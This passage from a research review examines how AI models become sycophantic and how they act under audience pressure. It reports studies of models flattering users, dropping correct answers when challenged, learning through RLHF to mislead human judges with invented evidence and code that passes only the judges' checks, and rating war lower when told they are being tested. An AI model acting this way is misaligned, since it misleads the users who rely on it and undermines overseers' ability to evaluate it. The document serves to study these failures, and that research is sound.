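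Agreement is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They examined three collections of human ratings:

- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
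- Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public compare two models' answers on an open website.
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose among four answers.

A language model scored how agreeable each answer was. In a check on 299 examples, it matched the majority of human raters 92 per cent of the time on whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

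| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the preferred answer was usually no more agreeable than the other. In HH-RLHF, agreement helped an answer more when the user had made a valid factual claim than when the user had made an invalid moral one. Some of the preference for agreement that Sharma and colleagues found there may therefore have been reasonable, although they did adjust for truthfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the training data are right, even reasonable choices could teach a model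 to agree with users in general, including those who are wrong.

Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Its users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Anthropic workers preferred it only slightly and the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred disagreement. But the Anthropic workers had the largest gap overall, and the collections differ in their prompts, instructions and models. A proper test would use the same prompts and randomly assign either their authors or other people to rate the answers.

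Differences between collections also complicate the argument about similar evaluators. Training on Chatbot Arena would encourage a model to agree more than training on Community Alignment would, since the latter would give it little encouragement to do so. What a model learns from repeated reward depends on who the evaluators are and what developers ask them to judge.

Choosing raters who didn't write the prompt may not be enough, because they can also find a wrong answer convincing. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed them. They asked crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, to compare these answers with corrections that explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model that Anthropic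 used to train its Claude 2 assistant scored the persuasive falsehood above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Across all the misconceptions, it scored the falsehood above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, although that may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare corrections gave no reasons.

People seem especially likely to favour agreement when the answer is about their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic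 or critical.

Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants were also 13 per cent more likely to want to return for similar questions. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so they may not have realised they were rewarding agreement.

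Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings. They compared support only with disapproval, not with a neutral response, so participants may have disliked criticism as much as they liked support. Still, these results suggest that if a developer trained a model on people's ratings of advice about their own disputes, the model would be rewarded for telling them they were right.

### When agreement appears during training

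Researchers first documented sycophancy in models that had already gone through preference training. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave such models multiple-choice questions from users who first described themselves and their views. The models tended to choose the answer that matched the user's description. Sharma and colleagues extended this work to ordinary conversations with five assistants of the time. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user doubted its answer. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

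These models are now several generations old, and testing a finished model can't show which stage of training made it sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues therefore followed Claude 2 through its reinforcement learning. Two kinds of sycophancy increased. The model increasingly adjusted its comments on an argument to suit the user's opinion of it, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers became less likely to repeat the mistake about the poem or to accept a wrong answer that a user suggested.

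Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. The reward did not discourage sycophancy strongly enough to remove it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through every stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Each model first learned to predict text. In the next main stage, supervised fine-tuning, it learned to imitate example answers. It then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Two of the three models then went through reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could verify.

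The researchers used three tests. The first measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, with 50 per cent as the neutral score. The third measured social sycophancy, the researchers' term for behaviour such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct advice and accepting users' version of events. In the table, higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

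| Test | Model | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoning correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoning correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Siding with opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
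| Siding with opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Each model's score after imitation was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training, so preference training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

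This is consistent with the formula, which allows agreement to rise or fall depending on which answers earn more reward. It also helps explain why the earlier stages matter, since preference training has much more agreement to amplify in a model that has learned by imitation to agree often than in one that almost never agrees. But SmolLM3 already sided with users on 92 per cent of opinion questions before preference training, which left little room for an increase.

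Yang and colleagues point out that preferences may have influenced the models indirectly. Much of the material for the imitation stage came from more advanced models that had been through preference training. If those models had learned from human ratings to agree, the smaller models could have learned it by copying them. The researchers could not check this because the developers of the advanced models have not published how they trained them.

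Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. The four data sources that triggered it most were all in the imitation stage, which also contained 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in the preference data, preferred answers triggered the pattern more strongly than rejected ones for all three models. This suggests that the preferences somewhat favoured sycophancy, although the researchers caution that the measurements don't establish what caused the models' behaviour.

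The largest late increase, in OLMo 3, is harder to explain. The model's rate of siding with users rose from 82 to 94 per cent during the stage with verifiable rewards, when no one was rating how much they liked the answers. Agreement can therefore grow for reasons unrelated to evaluators' preferences at that stage. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

Many developers now use a language model instead of people to rate answers, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They turned these values into grading instructions and trained a small model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with instructions that emphasised one of these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more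 often than models trained with instructions that played it down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows that well-meant instructions can encourage sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

### Approval without correctness

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing even when the user has expressed no opinion. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

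The researchers trained the question-answering model either with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena or with one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

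They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether the work came from the original model or the trained one.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong work accepted, before and after training |
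|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges approved the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly any more likely to be correct. The judges also became worse at recognising errors. The last column covers only problems that both models got wrong, so the increase there can't be due to the trained models getting more problems right.

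The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely more on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of these tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests, compared with 58 per cent for the original model's program. But it passed every test the judge wrote, while the original model's program failed the first.

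This is some of the best evidence that learners can discover an audience's preferences through repeated reward. The programming model learned from tests chosen to resemble what evaluators usually check, and what it learned also worked on new evaluators. In the forecasting tournament, people judged partly on their explanations likewise became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models did become more accurate and misled judges far less often when they were wrong, so the problem was probably the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small by today's standards, and judges with more time or expertise might have caught more errors.

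### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

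OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

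The episode fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues well. They expect the most bias when people rate answers to their own prompts, which is usually what someone pressing the thumbs-up button is doing. A developer who gives this feedback more weight could increase the reward for agreement even if no user's preferences have changed.

The same preferences also made the problem hard to notice. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The model's results on standard tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

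OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the new thumbs-up reward while keeping the other changes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI thought could make sycophancy worse in some cases. The thumbs-up reward therefore plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but how much it contributed is unknown.

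### Whether newer models agree less

Developers' own measurements suggest that sycophancy has fallen since then. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, from the benchmark tracker Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons longer before answering. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that, in early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. Both comparisons date from 2025.

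In 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 5 model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version, Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. A developer who measures only agreement could mistake such overcorrection for progress, since a model that criticises everything would get an excellent score.

Other measurements from 2026 show that the problem persists. The three small models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with users on more than 90 per cent of opinion questions in their final versions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models were, on average, about 7 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately when the prompt included a profile of the user. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, but the models included GPT-4o, so the result is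 a poor guide to the latest models.

Researchers can't combine these results into a single trend, because the tests measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models appear much more or less sycophantic depending merely on whether the user states something or asks it as a question. It also warns that the language models that usually score such tests have often not been checked against human judgment. Comparisons between successive models from one developer are more informative, but developers change many parts of training at once, so researchers can't tell from a lower sycophancy score whether the developer fixed the reward, the example answers or something else.

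## How models respond when the prompt names an audience

In the model experiments most similar to those on people, researchers keep the training fixed and change only the audience or evaluation described in the prompt. Any habits the model learned from preference training are present in every condition, so those habits alone can't explain a difference between conditions. Researchers can also ask the same model the same question in every condition without it remembering its earlier answers, which isn't possible with a person.

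### Pressure on a simulated auditor

Wang ran the audit experiment described earlier on twelve settings, each one model at one level of reasoning. Five settings used OpenAI's GPT-6 models, three used Anthropic's Claude models, and four used the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 with reasoning on or off.

The models estimated how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims. In all six cases the manufacturer had recorded less than the audit team expected. Half the trials included only management's explanation for the low figure, and the other half also included three documents supporting that explanation. Each setting produced 36 first estimates.

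Wang then sent every estimate back to the model with several separate follow-up messages. Most were unsupported challenges from the partner, the colleague, the outside reviewer or the client's finance chief, but one was a neutral request to confirm or revise the figure. Wang analysed 9,050 second-round trials.

The models responded to evidence in the first round. Without the documents, their average estimates lay 83 to 100 per cent of the way from the client's figure to the audit team's. With the documents, the average moved 20 to 70 percentage points closer to the client's figure in ten of the twelve settings.

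The table shows the average change after each challenge, as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the team's. In the case where the client recorded $850,000, a 10% change equals $110,000. Positive numbers mean a larger, more cautious allowance.

| Setting | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | Colleague: "too high" | Colleague: "too low" | Client: "too high" | Client: "too low" |
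|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | −7 | +16 | 0 | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | 0 | +23 | 0 | +18 | 0 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low reasoning | 0 | +14 | 0 | +11 | 0 | +3 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | −1 | +19 | 0 | +12 | 0 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | −4 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
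| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −14 | +13 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | −52 | +39 | −17 | +29 | 0 | +2 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | −59 | +77 | −18 | +50 | +3 | +71 |
| Qwen3.8, no reasoning | −56 | −8 | −42 | −30 | −17 | −20 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | −41 | +33 | −30 | +25 | −6 | +9 |

The partner shifted the average estimate significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the twelve settings, and the colleague did so in seven. Some of these results could be significant by chance, and correcting for this reduces the counts to eight and three. Rank mattered to some models. Sonnet 5.5 raised its estimate in every trial when the partner called it too low, but in none when a colleague did. The results for the two Qwen settings are less reliable, because many estimates also changed after the neutral message.

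The client had much less influence. When the finance chief called the estimate too high, no GPT-6, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 setting lowered it in any of 252 trials. Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of its trials and the Qwen settings in about a quarter. The reviewer from another firm shifted the average in seven settings and never had significantly less effect than the colleague, so favoring their own firm doesn't fully explain the models' responses. Wang concludes that the models distinguished people with a stake in the result from people without one.

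The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 changed their estimates almost only in the more cautious direction. Opus 5.5 changed its figure in 44 per cent of trials when the partner called it too low and in 11 per cent when the partner called it too high. When these models raised an estimate, they usually returned to about the audit team's figure and rarely went beyond it. The GPT-6 models had departed from that figure almost only when they had seen the client's documents, so returning to it meant undoing an adjustment based on evidence because the partner gave an unsupported opinion. In most of the other settings, the models followed the partner in both directions. Neither a model's size nor its level of reasoning explained which pattern it showed.

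A reader would not notice this from the written explanations. Models that changed their figure usually derived the new one from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of trials.

Wang also tested whether hinting at a personal reward would make the models more compliant. In some messages the partner added that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening and praised the model's work. Control messages contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, such as news that a team meeting had moved to Thursday. Compared with the controls, the hints reduced movement towards the challenger's position by 5.8 points of the gap. They also made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to a manager or partner, and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to independence or a related ethical concern.

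Praise may partly explain why the models changed their estimates less. Both hints complimented the model, and models also changed their estimates less when given an early version of the irrelevant remark, which implied that the partner approved of the working papers. A model might reasonably take a compliment as a sign that its estimate was sound. But praise doesn't easily explain the ethical warnings. Opus 5.5 called the client's job hint a threat in all its explanations and the promotion hint a threat in none. The auditing profession's code similarly lists a job with a client, but not a promotion within the firm, as a threat to independence.

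The models followed peers, mostly resisted the client and became more careful when offered a reward. Human auditors have behaved differently in earlier experiments. In one by Lord and DeZoort, which Wang cites, auditors were more willing to approve a misstated balance when a superior told them to, but their peers' norms had no significant effect. Other studies found that client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although very strong pressure led some to propose larger ones. The rules on independence are based on the assumption that career rewards make auditors yield, but recent evidence is mixed.

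However, no human auditors did Wang's task, so differences between the experiments could explain some of these contrasts. For example, the colleague in Wang's task made an explicit request, while the peers in the earlier experiment only set a norm. Most of the earlier experiments also applied pressure in only one direction, so they could not have shown whether anyone yields only towards caution.

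Committing to an answer also seems to have affected the models differently from people. In the 1989 experiment, people who had already stated their attitudes hardly shifted them towards their audience's views. Wang's models had also given an answer before they were challenged, yet many abandoned it.

### Judging a stranger and answering a user

Wang's models received the other person's opinion only after answering, but a user who describes a personal conflict makes the preferred answer fairly clear from the start. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give such users the same judgment they would give about a stranger. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

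The researchers first asked each of seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five versions of the instruction, and took the majority verdict as the model's independent judgment. They then gave the model the same text as a message from a user, with no instruction. Another model classified whether each response implied that the writer had acted wrongly, and it largely agreed with three human experts on a sample.

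Models often kept their criticism from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed the narrator in 188 of the 200 posts but did not express that judgment to the user in 52 of them (27.7 per cent), the lowest rate among the seven models. Llama 3.3 had the highest rate, 46.3 per cent, followed by GPT-5 with 40.6 per cent. Models rarely changed in the other direction. Llama blamed the user in only 4 per cent of the cases in which it had excused the narrator, and Claude in none. If the models had merely been inconsistent, one would expect more changes in that direction.

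But the two conditions differed in more than the audience, because only the first asked for an evaluation. A model may answer a story with sympathy or practical advice because the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict, yet the researchers counted any reply without blame as excusing the user. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) show in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that the form of a request can change the verdict. They rewrote posts from the same forum and found that changing only the point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 7.5 per cent for small edits such as changing a trivial detail. Changing how they asked for the verdict had an even larger effect, with a model giving the same verdict across all three ways of asking in only 35.7 per cent of cases.

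In a better comparison, both prompts would request a verdict, one about "the narrator" and the other about "me". Until someone runs it, the rates of 28 to 46 per cent are best read as the combined effect of addressing the person concerned and not requesting a verdict.

Li and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They compared models' replies with and without a note about the user's recent mood, and asked for no verdict in either condition. Models withheld blame 12.9 percentage points more often on average when the note described the user as lonely, and 10.3 points more often when it described distress. Even a note describing joy raised the rate by 7.8 points, so part of the effect may come from including any personal detail about the user.

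In responses to 400 posts expressing unpopular opinions, models seldom switched from disagreement to full agreement. More often, they found some merit in the opinion or avoided taking a position, and sad or distressed users received more of these evasive replies. A test that counts only explicit agreement would miss this behaviour.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

A prompt can also announce an evaluation without mentioning any person. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war. Each scenario described five factors as low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times with the basic prompt and ten times with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

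Across 12,800 ratings, that sentence lowered the models' average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, by between 5 and 27 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

The test sentence also changed which facts affected the ratings. The table shows how many standard deviations ratings moved when a factor went from low to high. These figures adjust for the narrower range of ratings under the test sentence, so they reflect more than a general drop towards zero.

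| Factor | Basic prompt | With the test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

With the basic prompt, the probability of success had the largest effect in 17 models. With the test sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect in 12. This was mainly because the probability of success mattered less, and the small increase for civilian victims could be due to chance. Four of the five factors lost influence in these models, whereas people who prepared for an unknown audience took more considerations into account.

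The models had a good idea of what this evaluator wanted, because the sentence named human values as the standard. The experiment is therefore closer to the condition in human studies where the audience's views are known. The models may also have treated the sentence as an instruction to apply human values, which would be ordinary compliance. Adding a sentence about a test of strategic skill could separate the effect of being tested from the effect of knowing what the test rewards. Chupilkin points out that the experiment doesn't establish deception and can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values".

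*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot study that presented the same requests as an evaluation or as ordinary use. Only one of four families of open models, OLMo 3, refused more often in the evaluation. The version of OLMo 3 without instruction training refused less often in the evaluation, so the increase probably came from that training.

### An audience whose views the model does not know

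People's thinking improved most when they were told, before answering, that they would have to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know. No published experiment appears to have tested models under this condition and measured their accuracy or integrative complexity. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, solved mathematics problems under two prompts. In one, they told the model that its reasoning would be reviewed and that it should show its steps. In the other, they asked only for the final answer, as briefly as possible. With 24 runs per condition, the model got one fewer answer right under the review prompt at medium reasoning effort and two more right at high effort, while its visible reasoning was more than a thousand characters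 longer.

These differences are too small to show whether the expected review helped or harmed accuracy. The comparison also combines the review with the request to show steps, so it can't separate their effects. Confident wrong answers fell from four to two at both levels of reasoning, but these counts are too small to support a conclusion.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, came closer to testing an audience whose views are unknown. In 100 debates, four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Depending on the condition, the prompt stated that university researchers with no stated opinions were observing and evaluating them, that an automated auditor was doing so, that researchers would be a passive audience, or that nobody was watching.

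The copies' vocabulary became about 25 per cent more varied during the debate when people were evaluating them, 22 per cent when a machine was, and 18 per cent when the audience was passive. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo caution that a varied vocabulary doesn't mean better argument. A text can also use many different words to defend a single point of view, so the result is weak evidence about integrative complexity.

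Other research uses "complexity" to mean how difficult a text is to read. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) reports that models asked to write for increasingly expert readers reliably produced longer answers, but did not consistently use more jargon or include more information. Longer answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has reasoned more about its audience.

Researchers already have the tools for the missing experiment. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) presents a program that scores integrative complexity automatically, though specialists have warned that simple rules for counting content can't capture it. Researchers could give models factual and policy questions, vary whether the audience is absent, unknown or known, and announce the audience before or after the first answer. All the prompts would have to ask for the same amount of explanation, or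 the experiment would have the same problem as Ahmed and colleagues' study.

### Deference, role-playing or evidence

A model assigned the role of junior auditor may adopt a partner's opinion out of deference, or because it is acting as junior auditors usually do. It may also treat the opinion as evidence, since partners tend to know more. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies an established distinction from social psychology between going along with others to gain acceptance and using their judgments as information. People are more likely to conform for acceptance when others can see their answers, while using others' judgments as information can also change their private opinions.

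A calculation shows when following someone else's opinion is reasonable. Suppose a model assigns an 80 per cent probability to answer A and 20 per cent to answer B, which is odds of four to one. A user who gets such questions right 60 per cent of the time says B. If the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, this multiplies the odds for B by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The odds for A fall to 4 to 1.5, so the model should still assign A a probability of about 73 per cent. Switching to B would give the user's opinion too much weight. If B comes instead from a textbook that is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds become 4 to 19, and the model should switch.

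*BASIL* (2025) proposes a test based on this kind of calculation, comparing the change in a model's stated probability with the change that Bayes' rule, the rule used in the example, would require given the model's own starting beliefs. The test can detect an excessive response even on questions without an agreed answer. However, a model that greatly overrates users' reliability could follow the rule and still agree with them too often.

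In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) separated the person who makes a claim from the person who sees the answer. They gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. Models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

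This suggests that models treat a user's opinion partly as information. But they followed an unsupported claim more often when it was the user's own than when the user attributed it to a friend or someone else, so the user's own opinion had some extra influence.

The researchers then varied the prompt, telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistake moved the models' answers by similar amounts in both conditions. The models had not simply ignored the instructions, because they answered questions about them and made a separate choice in which the best option depended on whether the user would receive the response.

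This is good evidence against the idea that models agree with false factual claims only when the user is watching. The habit could still have come from training that rewarded approval, and then persisted without an audience. Both prompts told the model that only correctness would count, which may have weakened any effect of the audience. The questions were also factual, while Li and colleagues studied criticism of the user's own behaviour, where tact is more obviously relevant.

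Shapira, Cheng and Orgad identified a very small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, so the two behaviours seem to share some mechanisms. Deference to users and deference to credible sources were also linked in Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's 98 per cent of the time, while the figures for Opus 5 were 21 and 27 per cent. Half of these suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made, so Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject some correct suggestions.

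Other studies test for influence that evidence can't explain. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) uses cases in which a model's own information and other people's choices support opposite answers equally strongly. A model that weighs only the evidence should have no preference. Models more often followed their own information in a medical task, but more often followed other people in a more uncertain legal task.

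*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) removes information that could bias a model from the prompt, records the model's answer, and then shows it that answer along with the full prompt. Models usually kept the blinded answer, but in a minority of cases some changed it in the user's favour, which the study interprets as knowing bias.

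The effect of role-playing is harder to isolate. The models in Wang's study may have reproduced how a careful professional behaves in texts about auditing, including reporting a job offer from a client. Wang suggests varying the role and the organisation in later experiments. If the same model, given the same figures, followed the partner when assigned the role of a junior auditor but not that of an independent expert, the role would explain much of its behaviour.

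It makes sense for a model to ignore a client who wants a smaller allowance, because the client benefits from it. But a finance chief who calls the allowance too low is usually arguing against the client's interest, which should make the opinion more credible. In Wang's results, the GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored that opinion too, though they often accepted it from the partner. They may have judged the speaker's role without considering whether the opinion served the speaker's interests. Their response may still be defensible, since some companies do want larger allowances, for example to save profit for a later year.

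The preference for caution also needs an explanation. If the partner's disagreement were simply evidence, it should have lowered estimates about as readily as it raised them. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found a similar imbalance when six older open models judged whether content was safe. When invented peers disagreed with them, the models switched to "unsafe" 75 per cent of the time but to "safe" only 17 per cent, though the two rates come from different sets of items.

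Models may treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which is often sensible in auditing and safety work. A model can then change its answer when challenged, even if it doesn't believe the challenger, because a false alarm seems the safer mistake. Researchers could test this by asking for the model's estimate of the probability of danger separately from its recommendation. If only the recommendation changes, the model has become more cautious.

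## Whether models reason better when their steps or their answers are rewarded

Developers who reward a model for being right rather than for pleasing an evaluator still have to choose between rewarding its final answers (outcome supervision) and rewarding its reasoning steps (process supervision). Researchers use "process" to mean several different things.

An evaluator can check whether each step of a solution is valid, as a teacher does when marking a proof line by line. They can also grade how convincing an explanation is, as readers did in the forecasting tournament, or approve an action because it looks likely to turn out well, before seeing the result.

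Grading explanations comes closest to what most people in the process accountability experiments faced, since they expected to justify their reasoning to someone who would judge its quality. Approving actions based on how good they looked in advance matches the promise behind process accountability in organisations, that bad luck won't count against a sound decision. Most of the research on models is about checking steps for validity, which resembles neither very closely, because a forecast about a foreign election has few steps that are simply right or wrong.

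### A right answer from two errors

Suppose Maria buys four packs of six pens and gives away nine pens, so she has 15 left. The table shows scores for three solutions to this problem, with the share of valid steps as the reward for process supervision.

| Solution | First step | Second step | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 9 = 15 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 × 6 = 26 | 26 − 9 = 15 | 1 | 0 |
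| C | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 9 = 16 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both steps in solution B are wrong, but the errors cancel out. Outcome supervision gives it the same reward as solution A, so training makes both errors more likely. Outcome supervision gives solution C no reward, although its first step is correct.

The outcome also depends on how the checker works. A program that compared only the result of each step with a reference solution would pass the second step of solution B, because that step gives 15.

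Most steps in real solutions are too varied for a simple program to check, so researchers often train a second model to estimate the probability that each step is correct. They call it a process reward model, and this report calls it a step grader. They then combine its scores into a single reward. Suppose it gives the two steps in solution B scores of 0.05 and 0.10. Multiplying them gives 0.005, the estimated chance that the whole solution is valid, and averaging them gives 0.075. If the model being trained adds eight true but pointless sentences that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.78, while the product falls to 0.003. Training on the average can therefore reward padding.

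### The first comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on primary school problems. They separately measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and, among correctly answered problems, the share in which human raters found at least one mistake in the reasoning.

The researchers used outcome supervision to train one model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and process supervision to train another to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a grader to choose one. They trained some graders on whether final answers were right and others on people's labels for individual steps.

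| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose its answer | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
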